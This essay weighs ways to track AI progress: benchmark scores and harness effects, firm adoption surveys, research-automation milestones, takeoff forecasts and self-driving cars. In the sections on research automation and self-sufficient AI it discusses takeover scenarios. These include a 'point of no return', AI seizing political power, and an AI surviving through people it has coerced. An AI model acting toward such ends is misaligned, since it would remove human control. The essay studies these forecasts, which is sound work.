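Scores on hard tests have risen fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025, and that OpenAI's model Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's score as 98%. Between the two results, Epoch AI issued a corrected set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026). Early models may have lost some points unfairly because of these errors, but the errors can't explain most of the rise.

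Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose nearly as fast. The test consists of small puzzle games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and what counts as winning. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and Astra scored 62.7% about six months after the test came out.

The gap between that score and Astra's 99.9% comes from the harness, the software that runs the model during the test. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The harness behind the higher score also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record of a long game. Changing the harness affected the score more than changing the model's reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the second harness, 34 points above its best result on the standard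 one.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which the site had also published, used scores from different harnesses. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

OpenAI had already found the same effect with Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They recommend testing models with the settings that best match real use. That advice serves OpenAI's interests, and ARC Prize has a decent reason to use a plain harness, because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. But customers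 always use a model together with the software around it, so a record of deployed use automatically covers both.

A test is saturated once the best systems score close to 100%, and it can't measure further progress. ARC Prize is already considering what its next test should measure, and says the fixed rules and definite goals of ARC-AGI-3 do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Scores on each new test tend to start near zero, so anyone who follows the headline numbers sees AI go from hopeless to nearly perfect over and over, with no common scale for comparing tests.

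SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, lost credibility for a different reason. It gives models real issues (bug reports and requests) that open-source software projects have already resolved, and it checks the models' solutions automatically. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Frontier models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, so they could gain points by remembering answers.

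Newman considered freezing a set of issues as a permanent test but dismissed the idea as impractical. He pointed out that the project maintainers who would normally judge a solution cannot be kept the same, and that solutions might leak into training data.

It seems that a test score can be wrong in either direction, and that months may pass before anyone notices. People who favour tracking deployment often say that tests overstate AI's abilities, and the coding agent Devin fits that complaint. According to Transformer's *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Devin was less impressive in hands-on trials than on SWE-bench, failing unexpectedly with some tools and producing slow, error-prone loops on complicated problems. But the plain harness on ARC-AGI-3 and the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified both made models look worse than they were.

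### How fast firms have taken up AI

Firms' use of AI has grown much more slowly than the scores. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* weighted the answers by employment and estimated in late 2025 that 11% of Americans used AI at work. That was a percentage point lower than before, and use had fallen sharply at firms with more than 250 people.

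More recent Census figures show AI use growing, but more slowly than test scores. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months in answers to the same survey question (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, August 2026; Alex Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, August 2026). The 11% and the 18% are different kinds of figure, so the gap between them doesn't show a jump in use.

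Other surveys find far more use, partly because their questions and respondents differ. The National Bureau of Economic Research surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article on the Japanese site @IT, reports that 69% of the firms used some form of AI. The executives used it for about an hour and a half a week, and 89% saw no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

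A Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses found an even wider gap between light and heavy use. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The 15% is much closer to a measure of deployment, because the 86% presumably includes many firms that use AI only occasionally, for example to write an advertisement. Among the owners who used AI, 84% reported no change in their workforce because of it. All the owners surveyed had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they may not be typical.

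FrontierMath scores rose from 5% to 98%, but the Census Bureau's measure of AI adoption by firms rose only from 18% to 22%. Low adoption could mean either that the models are less useful than their scores suggest or that firms are slow to change, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the tests are misleading.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor accept both explanations. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because a new capability has to pass through four steps before it has much effect. In a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan gave an example and a measure for each step.

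| Step | What happens | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new AI methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a product helps professionals | The gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably |
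| Adoption | People, teams or firms decide to use a product | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations, laws and norms adapt | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | The slow pace of organisational and legal change |

On this view, a benchmark result is evidence about invention, and people go wrong when they read it as evidence about the later steps.

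The last step can be slow, as it was with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity, and switching to it did not bring factory owners large savings. The gains came after owners redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

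The later steps also feed back into the earlier ones, because people learn from use what to fix. Self-driving cars and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, both improved through a loop in which better software produced better data, which in turn improved the software. AlphaZero surpassed every human within hours by playing against itself, but the cars took over two decades because each round required trials on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous. Some problems were hard to foresee, such as the Waymo cars Newman recalls in *Lab vs. Life*, which crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another incessantly.

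In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that "deployment is not diffusion", using "deployment" to mean making a product available, whether or not people regularly use it for real work. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Deployment milestones should therefore count hours of use or completed jobs rather than access or sign-ups.

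Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast does not depend on AI capabilities stalling, so Astra's scores do not refute it. The speed of adoption would be a much better test. If large firms reorganised around AI within three or four years and their productivity jumped, the comparison with electricity would look badly wrong. They also concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. People who object that deployment lags too far behind AI research to give any warning have a similar worry.

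Newman suggests several replies for those who expect faster progress. Programming is easier to practise in a laboratory than driving, and very strong programming skills might carry over to other work. AI might adapt itself to a job, so firms would not have to rebuild around it as factories did around electric power. Early adopters could also put slower rivals out of business. The point about adaptation seems particularly strong, since adopting electricity mostly meant rebuilding. An AI that can read a firm's existing documents and operate its existing software requires less rebuilding, though the firm would still have to decide what the AI may do and who is responsible for its mistakes.

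*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That may be right, but deployment is worth tracking either way.

### Self-pollution

Newman himself objects that milestones based on real work are "self-polluting". As AI improves, people give it the tasks it can do, so the tasks left over are always the ones it can't. He ran into this problem with a milestone he otherwise liked, the percentage of open issues in open-source software that an AI can resolve.

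Suppose a project receives 100 new issues in a month. An early AI resolves 30 of them, people resolve 50, and 20 remain open. A tester tries the AI on the open issues and it scores 0%, because it has already resolved every issue it could. Some years later, a far better AI resolves 80 out of 100 new issues, people resolve 15, and 5 remain open, but this AI also scores 0% when tested on the open issues.

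David Glazer, who commented on Newman's draft, suggested counting the closed issues that AI resolved without human help. This works much better in the example, but the last column shows how it can go wrong if fixes become so easy that users also report 400 trivial faults, such as spelling mistakes, and the later AI corrects them.

| | Early AI | Later AI | Later AI with 400 trivial issues |
|---|---|---|---|
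| Issues that AI closes | 30 | 80 | 480 |
| Issues that people close | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Issues still open | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| AI's score on the open issues | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AI's share of the closed issues | 38% | 84% | 97% |

The share rises from 84% to 97% although the AI has not improved. Weighting each issue by the time a skilled programmer would need reduces this problem. If the 80 ordinary issues would take an hour each and the 15 that people closed took 20 hours each, AI did 80 hours' worth of work out of 380, or 21%. Adding 400 three-minute corrections raises that only to 25%. The weighted figure also reflects better than 84% does that people still do most of the difficult work. However, someone has to estimate the hours, which will get harder once nobody does the easy tasks by hand.

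Newman accepts that the count of closed issues is noisy, lags behind events, and can't be used to assess a particular new model. It also depends on honest records of human help, because a programmer who rewrites half of an AI's solution may still credit the AI. Some closed issues will turn out not to be fixed, so counting only those that stay closed for a few months would be sensible. These problems don't seem serious enough to reject the count, because it at least changes when AI takes over more of the work, whereas the score on open issues can stay at zero forever.

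The same problem affects freelance work on sites such as Upwork, where the jobs that AI can do will tend to disappear from the listings. Glazer suggested tracking the types, numbers and prices of the jobs listed. If the price of simple translation collapsed while the price of legal translation held steady, that would be decent evidence of what AI could do, even if no listing mentioned AI. Self-pollution affects taxi rides much less, because a trip across town doesn't get harder when driverless cars improve. However, operators can still choose the easiest streets first.

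Self-pollution also affects OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor expect tasks to lose value once machines can do them cheaply, and people to move to tasks that machines can't yet do. AI could then take over nearly everything that offices did in 2026 and still not meet the definition, because that work would no longer be worth much. OpenAI could avoid this by fixing the list of work at a stated year, but a list from 2026 would describe less and less of what people did for a living.

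## The case for tracking AI research automation

An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready. It doesn't have to win over customers, build vehicles or wait for other firms to reorganise. If the model makes the company's researchers faster, the next model will arrive sooner and may speed them up again. Some people think this loop could become strong enough to change the world while taxis, employment and productivity figures still look ordinary. They argue that anyone who tracks only deployed systems will notice the change too late, so it is better to track how much AI research is automated.

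### Why GDP could move too late

The broadest measure of deployment is economic growth. Around 2020, forecasters commonly defined "transformative AI" by its effect on growth, and judged the speed of a takeoff by how quickly world output would double. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected that growth is only loosely connected to what people worried about AI want to forecast. For them the important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. It could come well before any visible disaster, for instance on the day a company finishes training a system that nobody will be able to control.

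Faster growth and a point of no return may depend on different AI capabilities, and each would follow after its own delay. Suppose AI that could double the growth rate is developed in 2030 but firms take six years to adopt it, while AI that could seize political power is developed in 2033 and takes one year to do so. The point of no return would then come in 2034 and the faster growth in 2036, even though the AI that could speed up growth was developed first. Anyone who expects faster growth and the point of no return to arrive together has to show that the capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

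Kokotajlo lists several ways in which economic growth from AI could come after the dangers. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might find it cheap. Rival superpowers might keep their best systems off the market. AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that governments could no longer deal with the other risks. In the scenario closest to research automation, AI speeds up research so much that laboratories build much more dangerous systems before the first useful tools have spread through the economy.

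These are possibilities, and he says that the point of no return could also come years after growth picks up. This makes the case against GDP easier to accept, because uncertainty about the order is enough to make GDP a poor warning sign. In a later comment he went further, saying that most of the risk comes from scenarios in which growth comes second. He also offers a historical precedent: by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on its old trend, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He warns against leaning on the analogy, which seems right, because it shows that power can shift long before output does but not how often this happens.

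Arithmetic also makes GDP a late sign of AI progress, because the AI-driven part of the economy starts small. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* separates that part from the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1 units out of 100 and doubles every three months, while the rest grows by 3% a year. The whole economy grows by 4.5% in the first year, 26% in the second and 294% in the third. The AI part grows sixteenfold every year, but a statistician might attribute the first year's GDP growth to something else.

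Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by five things other than GDP: whether smaller failures give warning of larger ones, whether the important AIs differ from one another, whether people are alarmed, whether many groups are at the frontier, and whether the world has already become strange. These are closer to what he cares about than GDP is, but much harder to score. Newman wanted milestones to concern the real question and to be straightforward to evaluate, and here those two criteria conflict.

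### Christiano's reason for expecting economic effects first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects to see plenty of warning in the economy. His best-known prediction is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, thinks this is very unlikely. The two argued about it for several hours in an online chat in 2021.

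Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI should exist a little earlier, because someone would have had a strong incentive to build it. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that could transform the economy, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Similarly, if a system could improve itself dramatically in a day, an earlier system could have done so in a month, and would already have transformed the world.

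Christiano expects AI to become gradually more useful to AI researchers until, at some point, the whole field moves twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. By then, he expects AI companies to have revenues probably in the trillions of dollars, with comparable sums going into research, so no small group could leap ahead with one clever idea.

Yudkowsky replies that small changes in a technology can greatly change what it does. In a nuclear pile, the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if this factor is 0.999 and grows without limit if it is 1.001. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the impact on the world. He thinks AI could cross a similar threshold, after which it improves itself, without a slightly less capable system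 having been profitable years earlier.

He also thinks regulation would keep AI's benefits out of GDP. A vaccine that takes a day to design still takes years to approve, so designing it in an hour changes very little. Similarly, he imagines a company whose technology is about to end the world. The company could use that technology to build a true self-driving car, but could not start selling the car before the world ended. Christiano answered that driverless cars would probably be in wide use by then, and that the question was whether their makers could add the improvements to cars already on the road.

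Regulation seems a good reason to doubt that GDP will give much warning, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI companies' revenues will, since nobody needs a licence to sell a coding assistant. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, saying that if he had to bet on a jump in income, he would bet on a lightly regulated field such as coding. Christiano expected Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to start out nearly useless and gain value fairly smoothly. Coding tools have since become part of many programmers' daily work without any explosion, which fits Christiano's view better. But this isn't much evidence against Yudkowsky, who said he would not be very surprised by either stagnation or a massive leap.

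Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree less about the probabilities than their tone suggests. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In the chat, he called a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused for a long time to use AI in AI research and then changed their minds.

Kokotajlo later discussed his essay with Christiano but did not convince him. Christiano replied that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than past technologies, so firms will have time to deploy each system before a substantially better one exists. This seems to be their main point of disagreement. If firms take five years to adopt a system and laboratories replace it every six months, the economy will always reflect models that are several generations old. Adoption by US firms rose by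 only four percentage points over eight months while test scores rose sharply, which suggests that deployment is still much slower than development, though that would change if an AI could install itself.

Even if Christiano is right, AI companies' revenues, investment, and research speed are better measures to track than a taxi count, because they are the early signs in his scenario.

### Cotra's six milestones

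"AI automates AI research" is too vague to be a milestone, because AI has been helping with the research for years. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, makes it more precise in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She asks how much output would fall if all the humans in a field stopped work, and how much it would fall if all the AIs did. This gives three thresholds:

- **Adequacy:** the AIs can produce something without any humans, however slowly and badly.
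- **Parity:** removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the humans.
- **Supremacy:** removing the humans would increase output, because they only get in the way.

Suppose a field produces 100 units a year with humans and machines together. The table shows how much it might produce without the humans or without the machines.

| Stage | Left without humans | Left without machines or AIs |
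|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 0 | Under 10 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 50 |
| Parity | 40 | 39 |
| Cotra's "full automation" | 75 | 15 |
| Supremacy | 101 | 5 |

These numbers are invented, except that the definitions require the first figure to rise above 0 at adequacy, overtake the second figure at parity, and pass 100 at supremacy. The two figures in a row don't need to add up to 100, because people and machines make each other more productive. For example, Cotra thinks farming yields would fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machinery, but the machines can't farm at all by themselves, so farming hasn't reached even adequacy. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human who helps a modern chess program contributes nothing.

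The "full automation" row is her own earlier definition, under which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she calls arbitrary. This definition puts full automation somewhat beyond parity but short of supremacy, so two forecasters who both say "AI research will be automated by 2030" could mean quite different events.

Cotra applies the three thresholds to both AI research and AI production, giving six milestones. AI production includes chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. She expects research adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't be totally shocked if it had already happened. But she guesses that if AI agents replaced all the researchers today, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. Research parity could take another couple of years.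 At that point there would in effect be millions of AI researchers instead of thousands, so she expects research supremacy within one more year.

She expects the resulting AIs to learn new skills from far less data, including the skills for operating robots, mines and factories. Reaching production adequacy, parity and supremacy would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. Production supremacy would mean that humans had nothing useful to contribute to almost any physical goal, including winning a war.

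The thresholds are clear, but nobody can observe them directly, because no company is going to send its researchers home to test them. Cotra says adequacy would be particularly hard to notice, since nobody would hand research over to AIs that could only just do it. A company could run a smaller version of the experiment by randomly assigning similar projects to people without AI, AI without people, and mixed teams, then comparing the results after three months. This would be better than guessing, though it would miss the work of coordinating a whole laboratory.

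### How long a takeoff might last

Researchers can ask how long an AI takeoff will take once they have set one milestone for its start and another for its end. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) measures from the first AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to the first that could readily automate 100%. He did the work for the funder Open Philanthropy. According to its report, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures takeoff from human-level AI, which is where Davidson's measurement ends.

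"Could" means that the measure counts tasks AI is able to do, even if nobody has handed any over. Davidson also gives separate odds for a clock that counts only the tasks in AI research and development. All the odds are conditional on AI reaching 100% by 2100.

| Takeoff lasts less than | Tasks in the world economy | Tasks in AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 10% | Not given |
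| 1 year | About 25% | About 10% |
| 3 years | About 50% | About 30% |
| 10 years | About 80% | About 70% |

The research takeoff looks slower only because it is measured from an earlier starting point. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before most other work. By the time AI could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, it could do more than 20% of AI research and would already be speeding up its own development. Someone who waits for the 20% mark in the general economy before tracking progress will therefore miss the start of that speedup.

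His estimates come from a model based on computing power. His best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute" to train as AI able to do 20% of them. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more and faster chips. He thinks it will probably grow more than fivefold a year during the takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. Closing a 10,000-fold gap would take nearly six years at the slower rate and two at the faster one, so a takeoff can be very fast without a sudden breakthrough.

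The gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them might also be much larger than Davidson assumes. Computers are already far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others, so AI could reach 20% using methods that don't help with the remaining 80%. Machines may already do over 80% of the thinking that people's work required in 1700, and that didn't bring full automation close. Davidson describes his probabilities as "very much in flux", and they depend heavily on his assumptions. He gives a 25% chance to a takeoff of under a year, but would give 40% if the most capable AI needed far less computing power than his median guess.

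He also expects deployment to lag behind capability. If people keep AI under control, he thinks AI might go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years, but take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% to over 95%. He expects a much smaller lag inside AI research, where there is less regulation and companies have a strong incentive to use their own AI. He gives about a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when the first AI that could disempower humanity appears. That puts him closer to Christiano than to Kokotajlo in their dispute, but 15% is still too high for anyone to rely on AI's economic impact as a warning.

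The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published a newer model in December 2025 that divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI takes over programming, until an "automated coder" could replace all the programmers at a leading AI project. In the second, AI gains research taste, meaning the judgement to choose good experiments and directions, until it could replace the researchers as well. In the third, AI that already outperforms human researchers keeps improving itself until it is far better than people at nearly all cognitive work. Separating these stages is useful because a company could automate all its programming and still need human researchers to choose experiments for years afterwards.

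Only some of the model's settings are based on data, and its makers guessed the others. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project revised several of them because AI had improved at coding faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. One setting is the time horizon an AI would need, at an 80% success rate, to count as an automated coder. Kokotajlo cut his median estimate from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. This lower requirement brings the first stage closer even if the speed of progress stays the same. The revision is a reasonable response to evidence, but it shows how much the forecast depends on one person's impression of an AI model.

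Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also reports that its author raised the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. The main reason was that AIs had become able to often complete large software projects whose results are easy to check. Much of AI research is harder to check, since it can take months and a great deal of computing power to find out whether an idea is any good.

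### What the laboratories report

Benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI research. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from a success rate of about 20% in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later, but adds that such tests can't reveal the effect on AI development. Measuring that effect requires evidence from inside AI companies, and two of them published some in September 2026.

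OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August, the company's research staff ran AI agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day at customer prices.

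These figures measure how much OpenAI uses AI, not how much faster its research goes. Three agents that run all night add at least three workdays to the total even if they produce nothing useful. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the 3.1 is work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. Researchers also ran more experiments per person, but OpenAI notes that it had much more computing power than in 2025, which could explain part of the increase.

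The agents' performance on the tasks is more informative. Their success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Only a minimal share of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. In the AI Futures model, this looks like good progress through the first stage and very little sign of the second. Requests for human technical help also fell, which is perhaps the most convincing detail because nobody was trying to improve that number. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments.

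Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a measure of how much of its AI research Claude does, along with figures on how it monitors its AI agents and how much of its computing power goes to safety work. The index rates the company's research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large portions of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

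To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports. The Chinese technology site compares the scale to the levels for driving, but levels with the same number are not equivalent. A human supervises the work at AL4, so in that respect it is closer to SAE's Level 2 than to Level 4, the level of driverless taxis.

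The jump from 1% to 26% in six months is less dramatic than it sounds. If most tasks were already near the top of AL3, a modest improvement could carry a quarter of them over the line together. Nor would it make research 26 times faster, or even twice as fast. If the tasks that Claude leads take up a share $p$ of the total work, and Claude made them instantaneous, the speed-up would be

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

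With $p = 0.26$, the formula gives a speed-up of about 1.35 times. It leaves out any extra work that cheap AI labour makes possible and the time people spend supervising. The result is close to Davidson's guess that automating 20% of AI research tasks would speed up progress by about 1.3 times, and automating 40% by about 1.8 times.

Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration of its research. One reason may be that the slowest remaining step limits the overall speed. The Decoder reports that Claude writes most of the company's code and that human review of that code has become the bottleneck. Doubling the amount of code again wouldn't help much until people or AI can review it faster.

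OpenAI and Anthropic both measured themselves. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published the result. Anthropic used its own model to judge its own model. A high number impresses investors and a low one reassures regulators, so it is hard to guess the direction of any bias. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and thinks governments should require companies to track AI research automation publicly. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly and to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own employees.

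Outside review has already proved useful. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic issued in February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A company that waits until AL5 to become concerned could miss most of that acceleration.

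Company policy also affects these measures. On 7 August OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and in the following week the computing power used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2%. Greater use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. A company's automation figures might therefore fall because it has restricted its best model, even if that model has not got worse at research.

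### Whether factories would hold the process back

Even if AI took over AI research completely, it would still need chips, electricity and people to maintain the machines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long AI would remain dependent on humans. Lee has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years. They discuss a late milestone, "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI and robots that could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. It roughly matches Cotra's production adequacy. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

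Lee's case rests largely on experience with machines that seemed ready. Six years earlier, he had seen Starship's delivery robots carrying lunches along pavements and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. He says Waymo basically has working software but will still need years before most taxis are driverless, because factories and regulatory approval take time. The software also took a long time to develop. It handled 99% of cases about ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

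Cotra draws a different lesson from self-driving cars. She thinks they were held back mainly by their limited ability to understand the road, not by the vehicles' hardware, and that humanoid robots have the same problem. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, but the robots aren't very useful. If the problem is their software, faster AI research could fix it, and many robots would already be available to run the improved software. Lee doubts that today's hardware is good enough. Robot hands lack the touch and fine control of human hands, and a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a broken elbow motor isn't worth buying.

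The timeline depends heavily on how many robots are needed. Roughly, if companies made 10,000 adequate humanoids this year and doubled production annually, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which fits her ten-year timeline. Lee talks of 100 million or a billion, and doesn't think the doubling can start until someone has built a robot that is durable enough and cheap enough to repair.

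Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chip production is already limiting them, and that very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks superintelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and develop small self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee's experience with delivery robots would then be irrelevant, but it is hard to say how likely this is because there is no comparable case to learn from.

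Lee's evidence about physical machines seems good, and it makes ten years look rather short for self-sufficiency. It is much weaker evidence against Cotra's three research milestones, because AI research doesn't require robots. The supply of chips for experiments is the physical limit that could slow research, and OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. A lab could therefore reach research parity, or even supremacy, while most taxis still have human drivers.

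For the later milestones, Lee and Cotra would both watch the number, cost and abilities of humanoid robots. Lee treats humanoids as the important sign because specialised robots tend to do 95% to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person, such as carrying parts to the machine. Cotra would also track how many people are needed to keep the current population of AIs running, which she guesses is in the tens of millions today. If that number fell to a few thousand, she thinks an AI could get by with a small group of people it had coerced or won over.

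## How automated driving has progressed since Autopilot

Lee and Cotra draw opposite lessons about robots from self-driving cars. The cars reached the public in two ways. Tesla sold driver assistance to ordinary motorists and kept improving it in the hope that drivers could eventually stop supervising it. Waymo, which never sold its system to motorists, worked on removing the driver completely in one small area, then enlarged the area. By late 2026 both companies offered rides with nobody at the wheel, but Waymo had driven roughly a hundred times as far that way.

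### From Autopilot to Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. A year later it began selling an option called Full Self-Driving, long before its software could handle city streets. A small group of customers received a test version for those streets in October 2020, and by the end of 2022 any North American owner who had paid for the option could use it. The newer software makes turns, stops at traffic lights and can follow a whole route, which is far more than Autopilot did in 2015, but the SAE level has stayed the same.

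Driver supervision was a weak point. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, later investigated Tesla's self-driving technology after 58 incident reports, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

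Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with safety staff in the cars. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that the fleet had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by late July 2026 and a million by early September, after Tesla took the safety staff out of most of its cars outside the San Francisco Bay Area. The total was nearly two million by the end of September. Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles by then.

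Tesla said that it had recorded no notable incidents up to July. This is weak evidence of safety, because the distance covered was only 380,000 miles. Waymo's cars in California have about six collisions per million miles, counting every minor contact, and at that rate they would have only about two over the same distance.

The service is also limited to fairly easy driving. In October it covered only parts of six metropolitan areas, kept mainly to low-speed routes and mostly avoided highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). In the Bay Area every car still had a safety driver. By mid-November the driverless service ran around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), which counts Dallas and Fort Worth separately.

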